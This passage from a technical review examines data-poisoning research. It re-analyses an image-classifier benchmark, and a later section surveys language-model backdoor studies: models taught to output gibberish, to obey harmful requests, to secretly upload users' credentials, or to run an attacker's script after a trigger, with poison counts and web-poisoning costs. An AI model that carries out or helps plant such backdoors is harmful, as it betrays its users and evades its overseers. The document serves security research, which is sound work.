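A low from-scratch score is weak evidence against the original papers. Shafahi et al., Zhu et al. and Saha et al. all described victims who start from a trained network, so an attack's failure against a network trained from scratch doesn't contradict their claims. (Shafahi et al. called their second setting "end-to-end training", which could be mistaken for training from scratch, but they say that the network began with pretrained weights.) The tests with other networks are more damaging, because a victim who fine-tunes a ResNet-18 is the kind of victim all three groups had in mind.

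Training from scratch is a fair test of the wider warning, though. Both triggerless papers describe an attacker who leaves doctored pictures on the web for a scraper to find. Judging by these results, the older attacks have almost no effect if the scraped pictures go into a huge dataset for training a new network. They become dangerous only if the poisons reach the smaller dataset later used to adapt the network. The spam filter example suits these attacks better, because a company that updates an existing filter with recent mail is fine-tuning it, and a competitor can add messages to that mail by sending them.

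Victims with only a few thousand labelled photographs very likely use transfer learning more often than they train from scratch. Zhu and colleagues describe transfer learning as common in industry when labelled data are scarce, and Aghakhani and colleagues add that it avoids training a whole network, though neither paper includes a count of the organizations that use it. Transfer learning also gave higher accuracy in the Maryland study. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch classified 59.7% of test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for one that started from CIFAR-100 features. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 68.6% and 79.5%. Public pretrained models have also made transfer learning easy. The main exceptions are the few organizations that train those public models, and many others inherit whatever they produce.

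Researchers may also have favored fine-tuning because attacks are faster to test that way. On the graphics cards that Schwarzschild and colleagues used, 100 trials took 4.5 hours with a frozen feature extractor and 455 hours with training from scratch.

The white-box assumption is more plausible if most victims reuse public networks. Shafahi and colleagues defended it this way, arguing that many people use the same few well-known networks as feature extractors. An attacker who correctly guesses which public network the victim downloaded has the victim's exact weights. If the victim also freezes those weights, the attack takes place under the conditions in which Convex Polytope succeeded in every trial. The victim can easily make the guess less useful by retraining all the layers.

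## How much the attacker may change, and the size of the training set

Every test of a poisoning attack also limits how much the attacker may change each pixel, how large a trigger patch they may use, and how many training images they may alter. The original papers set different limits, some of them generous. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied each limit, starting with the one on pixel changes.

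### A tighter limit on pixel changes

Schwarzschild and colleagues complained that some attacks described as clean-label produced images that no careful person would accept. They cited a cat that Feature Collision had made unrecognizable and an airplane that Convex Polytope had covered in noise. They therefore repeated the four rebuilt experiments while limiting the changes to 8/255, a bound taken from research on attacks that alter images at test time.

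| Attack | Baseline bound | Baseline success | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | none | 92% | 7% ± 2.6 |
| Convex Polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% ± 4.0 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% ± 3.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 16/255 or 8/255 | 69% | 59% ± 5.0 |

They write that the tighter bound made every attack significantly less effective, but the evidence supports this for only two of them. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by eight points and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor's by ten, but each drop is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, which is too small to be statistically significant.

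The Hidden Trigger Backdoor's bound may not have changed. The study's main text and its list of baseline settings both give 16/255 as the baseline, but the appendix on this test gives 8/255 and states that nothing changed, although the table beside it lists a fall from 69% to 59%. If the appendix is right, the two percentages are measurements of the same experiment. That might also explain why other parts of the study use 59% as this attack's baseline.

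Feature Collision's success rate may have collapsed more because the limit weakened its overlay than because it restricted the fine pixel changes. The rebuilt attack blends 30% of the target into each base image, which changes each pixel by 0.3 times the difference between the two photographs. A limit of 8 leaves the overlay intact only where the photographs differ by less than 27 of the 255 levels. Where a pale frog covers dark water and the difference is 150, the overlay needs a change of 45. Shafahi and colleagues' attack needed the overlay against victims who retrained every layer, as the victim did in this test. It did not need the overlay against frozen extractors, where a bound of 2/255 was enough. This explanation assumes that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the bound from the original base image, as their benchmark does.

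In the Clean-Label Backdoor, the bound applies to the finished poison, including the patch. Halving the bound makes the ship easier to recognize without the patch and makes the patch fainter. Both changes make the victim model less likely to learn the patch.

### Patch size and pattern

The two backdoor attacks had used patches of different sizes, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both attacks with three sizes:

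| Patch | Share of a CIFAR-10 image | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.9% | 86% (baseline) | 20% |
| 5 by 5 | 2.4% | 97% | 33% |
| 8 by 8 | 6.3% | 100% | 69% (baseline) |

The second attack had a patch seven times as large as the first, which narrows the gap between the baselines of 86% and 69%. With equal patches, the gap is between 31 and 66 points, although the two victims still differ in other ways.

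For the Clean-Label Backdoor, this test enlarges the patch both in the training images and at test time, so it can't show which change matters more. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) treats the two separately, because an attacker who has to put a sticker on a stop sign is limited at test time but can choose any trigger strength for the training images. The poisons may hardly influence the model if the training trigger is very weak, or if it is so strong that it makes them too easy to classify. The paper's theory covers linear models, though its motivating example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 2-by-2 corner trigger.

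Schwarzschild and colleagues also swapped the two attacks' patch images, resizing each to fit the other attack. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor's success rate fell from 59% to 51%, which could be chance. The Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2%, even though only the pattern on nine pixels had changed.

They don't explain this, but the perturbation bound suggests a possible reason. Suppose the patch covers a dark pixel with value 60 in one ship photograph and a bright pixel with value 200 in another. A black patch pixel, clipped to a change of 16, lowers both, to 44 and 184. A white one raises both. A grey one with value 120 raises the dark pixel to 76 and lowers the bright one to 184. A black-and-white patch therefore raises and lowers the same pixels in nearly every poison, while a patch with intermediate shades leaves a different pattern on each. The consistent pattern is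 much easier for the victim model to learn. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor avoids the problem because its patch never appears in the training images and so is never clipped. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the swapped-in patch having intermediate shades after resizing.

### One percent of a growing training set

Poisoning papers usually state the budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a 1% budget is equally effective in small and large datasets by running each attack in its baseline setup with training sets of 500 to 50,000 images. Most entries in the table come from about 50 trials and have standard errors of up to seven points.

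| Training images | Poisons | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

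With a 1% budget, which of the two triggerless attacks works better depends on the size of the training set. Convex Polytope is about twice as effective as Feature Collision on 500 images, the two are tied on 20,000, and Feature Collision succeeds three times as often on 50,000.

Schwarzschild and colleagues report the trends without explaining them, so these explanations are guesses. Convex Polytope's victim trains only a last layer, which receives 512 features per image. With 500 training images, such a layer can normally fit any set of labels, including the poisons' labels. With 50,000, it can't fit every label and may classify some poisons as frogs, in which case the attack's guarantee no longer holds. Using 500 poisons instead of five may not help much, because the attack tends to give some of them little weight.

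The Clean-Label Backdoor seems to have no effect until it has about 300 poisons. Its victims train from scratch, and networks trained on so few images make many mistakes. A ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 images gets 40% of test images wrong, so if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would come up 4.5% of the time without any attack. The early success rates of 2% to 6% may therefore be ordinary errors. The later rise could come from the number of poisons or from longer training. The baseline victim made 100 passes through the data in batches of 128, or 400 weight updates for 500 images and 39,100 for 50,000. If the number of passes stayed the same as the training set grew, the number of updates grew along with the number of poisons, and the two causes can't be separated.

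The other two attacks improved mainly with the first increases in the number of poisons, and beyond 100 the differences are mostly within the noise. More poisons give Feature Collision more varied base images, which it needs when the victim retrains every layer. They also let the Hidden Trigger Backdoor cover more of the region where patched frogs lie, but 100 poisons may already cover it well.

### The same number of poisons among more clean images

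Each attack had a different victim in that experiment, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it in their benchmark's transfer-learning setting, with a frozen feature extractor and a bound of 8/255 for every attack. The Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 5% for every training-set size, and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor's never exceeded 10%. Feature Collision's varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. Convex Polytope's rose from 19% to 33% at 2,500 images, then fell to 4% at 50,000.

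In another test, they kept the training set at 2,500 images and changed only the number of poisons. Feature Collision's white-box success rate rose from 23% with 50 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. They describe the gains from larger budgets as almost always small, which is true of the backdoor attacks but clearly wrong for Feature Collision.

Put side by side, the two tests show what happens when the number of poisons stays the same and the amount of clean data grows:

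| Poisons | Training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

With 250 poisons, making the training set ten times as large cut Feature Collision's success rate from 93% to 14%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because 250 poisons replace every ship in the smaller set. With 100 poisons, 150 ordinary ships remain in that set, and the success rate still fell by 36 points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. Clean data therefore dilutes these attacks. A percentage describes the attacker's budget poorly, but for these attacks the number of poisons alone isn't enough either.

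### What budget is realistic for images?

To estimate how many images one attacker could get into a scraped dataset, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied between five images (frogs) and 14 (dogs). The five largest sources together supplied only 20 to 36.

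Someone who controlled the largest source would therefore have 5% to 14% of one class, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of a ten-class dataset. This is why Schwarzschild and colleagues consider 25 poisons among 250 images of a class a large budget. With more classes, the share of the whole dataset shrinks quickly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attacker who poisoned 10% of one class would have altered

$$\frac{10\%}{1000}=0.01\%$$

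of the data. The Clean-Label Backdoor's inventors had used 0.15%, which is 15 times as much.

The Google count is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who takes over one existing website. But an attacker can also post on many sites, and someone who scrapes thousands of pictures per class will go far beyond the first 100 results. A small share can also be a large number of images. In ImageNet, 0.01% is about 130. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost about $60. LAION-400M has roughly 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000. The price is low because such collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change the pictures they serve.

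### Language models and 250 documents

If a percentage misleads for images, it could mislead much more for language models, whose training sets vary far more in size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attacker added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of the dataset's size.

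The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who kept the smaller model's percentage for the larger one would have prepared about 22 times as many documents as necessary.

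Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other attack goals. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned training examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

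Their proposed explanation is that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data. When they put more poisoned examples in each training batch, the attack needed more of them in total, as this explanation predicts. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

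### Harder behaviours need more poisons

Other researchers have since found that the number of poisons needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisons for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model agree to harmful requests. The threshold stayed about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters.

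In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that runs commands for its user. The backdoor makes the model add a command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker when the system date is in 2026, without mentioning it in its reply. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly worked from about 1,000, while the poisoned share of the data did not predict whether it worked. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

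The number of clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisons outnumbered the clean examples, only seven of 27 did. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all its training data, so they could easily meet the 750-example minimum. That minimum would matter much more to someone who could only contribute examples to another company's dataset.

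*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest limit on the 250-document result. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a model run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script, then put the poisoned models through three stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs. With 2,500, a four-billion-parameter model gave the command for 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger, a rare string of symbols. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, roughly 500,000 documents, the average over three runs was 10.5%. At that share, a different trigger, file paths containing the word "anthropic", reached 92.7%.

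A prompt counts as a success in these rates if any of 32 attempts produces the command. With a single attempt, the 92.7% rate falls to 50.9%. Results from single runs also vary a lot. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues changed both the goal and the later training from the gibberish experiment, so it isn't clear which change made 250 documents too few.

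| Study | What the trigger does | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Model agrees to harmful requests | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Model produces gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Model secretly uploads credentials | At least 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | Model runs the attacker's script after clean training | More than 250; weak at 2,500 |

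*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a language model's training data. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. At the same rate, 2,500 documents would take almost two million pages, and 500,000 would take about 385 million.

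### Why does clean data dilute some attacks and not others?

Feature Collision lost most of its effect when the clean data grew tenfold, while the gibberish backdoor lost almost none when its clean data grew twentyfold. One difference is that the clean data contradicts Feature Collision. A triggerless attack like this has to make the victim model classify one particular frog as a ship, and every additional frog photograph with similar features is evidence against that label. Ordinary text almost never contains the backdoor's trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the phrase's effect. Still, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone.

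Frozen features may be another reason. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a simple model in which the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. If the features are frozen, training tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A test example with the trigger lies a distance $\alpha$ along the same direction, so the attack's total effect grows with $\pi\alpha^2$. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the effect grows with $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the effect constant as the poisoned share falls, the attacker needs

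$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(frozen features)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}.$$

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the training set, the trigger has to be ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and three simpler datasets, weaker triggers were also enough to attack networks that learned their features.

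But this theory doesn't predict that the number of poisons needed stays constant. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned share fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. According to the theory, the trigger should have needed to be about twice as strong, but the same kind of document worked equally well. The theory also predicts that the Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate should stay the same when the patch and the 1% share do, but the success rate rose from 6% to 92%. The theory's formulas include the poisoned share but not the number of examples or the length of training.

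The language-model attackers also had a much easier task than the image attackers. They could write anything in a poisoned document, with no perturbation bound and no need to keep a correct label, and the gibberish backdoor only had to make the model output gibberish, not a particular answer. The closest image attack is *BadNets*, which uses a visible patch and wrong labels. A clean-label attacker can't assume that 250 images will be enough.

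## The standardized benchmark and its scores

Schwarzschild and colleagues had shown how much each attack depends on its test conditions. But the attacks still had different victims, bounds and budgets, so nobody could rank them. The Maryland benchmark runs the same tests on the four older attacks and two from 2020, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

### The rules

The benchmark uses a fixed random seed to pick target images from the test set and base images from the training set. Every attack gets the same 100 draws, so none can score well just because its targets were easier. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and a backdoor attacker may use any 5-by-5 patch.

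In the transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim freezes a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on the first 250 images of each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker may alter 25 of these 2,500 images and has the weights of one ResNet-18, the same network the white-box victim uses. The black-box score is the average for two other victims, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11.

In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all 50,000 images, and the attacker may alter 500. The score is the average for a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. The attacker's budget in both tests is 1% of the training images but 10% of one class, because all the poisons come from the same class.

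Training follows common practice, with SGD, normalized pixels, random crops and horizontal flips. Victim models trained from scratch run for 200 epochs. Transfer-learning victims start from a network trained on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then train on the poisoned images for 40 epochs at a low learning rate.

The published paper also includes transfer-learning and from-scratch tests on TinyImageNet. The transfer-learning tests use a VGG16, a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2, all pretrained on the first 100 of the dataset's 200 classes. The from-scratch test uses a VGG16 and has only 25 trials per attack. The other tests have 100 trials per victim network on CIFAR-10 and about 100 per score on TinyImageNet.

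### Six attacks under the same conditions

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
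| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks almost never work against a victim who trains from scratch. The exception is Witches' Brew, which Geiping and colleagues designed for that setting. Its 26% success rate is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The average would probably have been much higher with a second ResNet in place of the VGG11.

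Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack on a white-box transfer-learning victim, but its success rate falls by about nine tenths when the victim uses a different network. On CIFAR-10, it then performs no better than the other attacks.

The ranking of the older attacks depends on the dataset. Feature Collision beats Convex Polytope by 35 points on TinyImageNet, almost six times the standard error of the difference. On CIFAR-10 it trails by 11 points, less than twice the standard error.

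Some of the low scores may not reflect the poisons, because a clean network sometimes gives the attacker's label by chance. A ResNet-18 that starts from CIFAR-100 features and trains on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images misclassifies about 20% of test images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, roughly 2% of trials would "succeed" without any attack. For the two black-box networks, the figure would be about 2.5%. These are estimates because the score tables don't include a victim trained on clean data.

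The Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded five times in the white-box test on CIFAR-10. Accidents alone would give about two successes, so the five could easily be luck. The five black-box scores on CIFAR-10 are a few points above the accidental rate, but are too close together to rank because each has a standard error of about two points. When networks were trained from scratch, Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and the Clean-Label Backdoor together had nine successes in 900 trials. Clean networks would probably have produced six or seven.

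Easy targets may partly explain Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet. The VGG16 victims classify only 58.7% of test images correctly, so there is about a 41% chance that a clean network already misclassifies a random target. TinyImageNet therefore seems to have many more unsteady targets than CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues found such targets easy to attack. Easy targets can't be the whole explanation, because Feature Collision and Convex Polytope had the same targets and succeeded once in 50 trials between them. Accidental hits can't explain the 44% either, because each image has 199 wrong labels.

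### How the Clean-Label Backdoor fell from 86% to 1%

The Clean-Label Backdoor is the best attack for tracing a fall step by step. Its rebuilt original experiment and the benchmark's from-scratch test on CIFAR-10 both have 500 poisons among 50,000 images and a victim who trains every layer, so relatively few settings differ:

| Setting | Rebuilt experiment | Benchmark | Success with only this change |
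|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, crops and flips | no | yes | 1% |
| Perturbation bound | 16/255 | 8/255 | 10% |
| Victim's network | narrow ResNet | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, VGG11 | 80% (ResNet-18) |
| Patch | 3 by 3 | 5 by 5 | 97% |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 200 | not tested |
| All of these | | | 1% on average, 0% on ResNet-18 |

The first row is enough to explain the whole fall. Normalization and augmentation changed together, but augmentation is the more likely cause because Turner and colleagues had found that crops and flips defeat a one-corner patch. The switch to ResNet-18 made little difference, and the larger patch helped the attacker.

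The tighter bound would still help protect a victim who trained without augmentation. The attack might then succeed about 10% of the time, or somewhat more with the larger patch. With augmentation, the success rate is already down to 1%, so the bound can't lower it further. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the number of poisons and the size of the training set in the benchmark's transfer-learning test, but they don't report running the from-scratch test without augmentation or with a looser bound.

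Convex Polytope's benchmark score is much lower than the effects of the individual changes would suggest. In its rebuilt experiment, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Success fell to 80% with only the tighter bound, but rose to 100% with only a CIFAR-100 feature extractor and to 98% with only the change to 25 poisons among 2,500 images. With all three changes, the benchmark score is 33%.

The larger training set doesn't explain the lower score. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the benchmark's transfer test with five poisons among 500 images, as in the rebuilt experiment, the attack did even worse, at 19%. Two main explanations remain. The tighter bound may reduce success more when the features come from CIFAR-100. The training of the last layer also changed, from ten passes with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1 to 40 passes with SGD at 0.01, but the study didn't test that change alone.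 Zhu and colleagues had deliberately made their victim models overfit, so gentler training may have removed something the attack depends on.

### Mistakes in the published scores

The paper has two sets of transfer-learning scores for CIFAR-10, one in the main text and one in an appendix. They agree on Bullseye Polytope but differ on the four older attacks:

| Attack | Main text, white-box | Appendix, white-box | Main text, black-box | Appendix, black-box |
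|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |

The appendix scores are identical to those in the 2020 preprint of the paper. The main-text scores match those on the benchmark's website, and the white-box scores also match those in the published test of different training-set sizes. All eight scores are higher in the main text, which would be unlikely if the test had not changed. The simplest explanation is that the researchers reran the test before publication and forgot to update the appendix. The broad conclusions are the same with either set, but anyone who compares a new attack with "the Feature Collision score" should say which one they mean.

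The preprint also helps explain why the Hidden Trigger Backdoor has two baselines. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 59% in the 2020 preprint and 69% in the published version, but some comparisons in the published version apparently still use 59%.

This attack's from-scratch score also contains an arithmetic mistake. The attack succeeded in 0%, 4% and 1% of trials on the three networks, which averages 1.67%, but the paper and the website both list 2.67%. One of the three rates could be wrong instead of the average, but the average is below 3% either way.

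A larger discrepancy concerns Feature Collision against black-box victims on TinyImageNet. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list a success rate of 32% on the website but 2% in the paper. The error bar in the paper's appendix supports the lower figure. It is five percentage points, the value used for attacks with fewer than five successes in 100 trials, whereas a rate of 32% would have given 4.7. The other black-box scores on TinyImageNet, all below 11%, also support the lower figure. The website labels the from-scratch victim on this dataset a VGG11, which is probably another mistake, because the only VGG in the paper's lists of trained TinyImageNet networks is a VGG16.

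It is also tempting to read the from-scratch scores on TinyImageNet as a win for Bullseye Polytope, with 44% against 32% for Witches' Brew. With 25 trials each, that is 11 successes against eight. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44\times0.56}{25}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{25}}\approx 13.6\text{ points}.$$

The two attacks share the same targets, so comparing them target by target could be more precise. But even if Bullseye Polytope succeeded on all eight of the targets that Witches' Brew did, their results would differ on only three targets. If two equally good attacks differed on three targets, one attack would succeed on all three a quarter of the time. A 12-point gap would need about 130 trials per attack to reach two standard errors.

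### The wording changed between 2020 and 2021

In the preprint's abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the impressive results of poisoning attacks are largely "artifacts of inconsistent experimental design". They add that researchers had tested the attacks in "contrived scenarios" and that the attacks "fail in realistic settings". In the published paper's abstract, they write only that existing methods "may not generalize to realistic settings", and they call the earlier work "valuable prototypes".

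The results also changed. The preprint's benchmark covers only the four older attacks, with versions of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope that use several networks, and none scores above 24% in any test. The published version adds TinyImageNet and the two newer attacks, which brings in success rates of 100% in transfer learning and 26% in training from scratch. Those results would have made the phrase "fail in realistic settings" hard to defend.

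The published abstract's claim that the attacks are "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup" is also more accurate about the four older attacks. All four worked again in the rebuilt experiments, whereas "artifact" suggests that the effect was never there. Inconsistent design prevents comparison between attacks, but it can't raise the success rate of any of them.

The preprint has a third CIFAR-10 test, in which the transfer-learning victim retrains every layer instead of only the last one. Feature Collision's white-box score was 4% in this test, compared with 16% when the victim froze the feature extractor. Convex Polytope's was 17%, compared with 24%, so retraining every layer may have weakened it only slightly. The public score tables omit this test, so they have no score for Bullseye Polytope against a victim who fine-tunes the whole network, which is a common way to use a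 public model.

### Is the benchmark fair to the attackers?

An attack can score badly because its inventors tuned it for other conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues took many of their attack settings from the original papers, and they don't report searching for better ones under the benchmark's rules. The Clean-Label Backdoor is probably affected most, because the benchmark's 5-by-5 patch seems to rule out the four-corner version, which works even when training uses data augmentation.

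Using a single attacking network also lowers the scores of attacks designed to use several. In the preprint, using several networks raised Convex Polytope's black-box score from 4.5% to 12.5% with the same 25 poisons, and Feature Collision's from 3.5% to 6%. The public score tables don't include these versions. The researchers respond to such complaints by pointing out that the benchmark is open, so anyone with a better-tuned attack can submit it.

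Schwarzschild and colleagues say they kept the number of networks small because every trial requires retraining a victim, and they wanted laboratories with modest computing resources to be able to take part. They give the same reason for allowing only 25 poisons in the transfer test. It is a good reason for the from-scratch test, where scoring a single attack on CIFAR-10 already takes 300 full training runs.

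All 100 white-box transfer learning trials on CIFAR-10 use the same pretrained ResNet-18. If that network is unusually easy to poison, every trial is affected, and the standard error doesn't show it. Schwarzschild and colleagues had criticized earlier papers for the same practice. Drawing from ten networks, as in their rebuilt experiments, would have required pretraining nine more networks once, but no extra trials.

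The images are also small. Even TinyImageNet's are only 64 by 64 pixels, though an attacker can change four times as many pixel values as on CIFAR-10, within the same bound. Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope both had higher white-box scores on TinyImageNet, which is consistent with the extra pixels helping. But Convex Polytope's score was lower, and the networks and number of classes changed as well. Real systems often use much larger photographs, and these results can't be reliably extrapolated to them. Schwarzschild and colleagues explain that they covered only images because image classification was by far the most common setting in the poisoning literature.

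The 8/255 bound may be too strict for the threat that motivates the paper. Schwarzschild and colleagues worry about web datasets such as Open Images, which they point out has too many images (about nine million) for anyone to check properly. An attacker who expects no check has little reason to keep the poisons within 8/255, or even to keep their labels correct. The bound makes sense if the victim checks the data, and it stops attacks from scoring higher by distorting images more. But a low score under this bound doesn't show that a victim who skips the check is safe.

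The benchmark is too generous to attackers in one respect. Its website offers the pretrained networks for download, including those used as black-box victims, so someone who wanted a high black-box score could make poisons using the victim networks themselves. New entrants must post their poisoned images online so that others can check the scores, but the images alone wouldn't reveal which network the entrant had used.

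### Six attacks, five years later

The benchmark's designers hoped its public score tables would become a running record of the strongest attacks, but in June 2026 the tables still listed only the six attacks from the paper. This is weak evidence about how much researchers use the benchmark, because they can follow its protocol or use its fixed targets without submitting a score.

The benchmark's low scores may limit its use for testing defences, because a defence can only be tested against an attack that works without it. When Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix against the four older attacks, the success rates on undefended victims were much closer to those in the rebuilt original experiments than to the benchmark scores. In the benchmark, only Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew succeeded often enough to give a defence much to stop.

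## Later attacks designed for victims who train from scratch

The older attacks almost never work on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, mainly because of what they optimize. Geiping and colleagues showed this by changing only the attacker's objective. They kept the rest of their own attack the same and replaced its objective, called gradient matching, first with Bullseye Polytope's and then with Feature Collision's. They also ran MetaPoison, an earlier attack on victims who train from scratch, with its own procedure. The attacker could alter 1% of CIFAR-10, and each rate covers ten target images with eight victims per target:

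| Attack | Small six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% ± 9.4 | 90% ± 3.9 |
| Bullseye Polytope's objective | 79% ± 7.7 | 4% ± 3.6 |
| Feature Collision's objective | 53% ± 12.9 | 1% ± 1.2 |
| MetaPoison | 35% ± 11.0 | 43% ± 8.3 |

On ResNet-18, the first three attacks had the same budget, bound (16/255) and kind of victim, but one succeeded nine times out of ten and the other two hardly ever did. The older objectives did work on the small network, where they had a very loose bound of 32/255. Feature matching can therefore survive training from scratch, but it seems to do so only in easy conditions.

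### MetaPoison looks two steps ahead

The attack in *MetaPoison* follows training for only two steps at a time instead of differentiating through the whole run. Starting from some weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the training loss covers both clean and poisoned images. The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels to lower the loss for calling the frog a ship at $\theta_2$.

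Poisons tuned on one network worked only for that network at that point in its training, so the attacker uses 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and averages the results. After every change to the poisons, each network trains for one more pass through the data. A network that reaches the last stage starts again from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to work for many starting weights and at many points in training.

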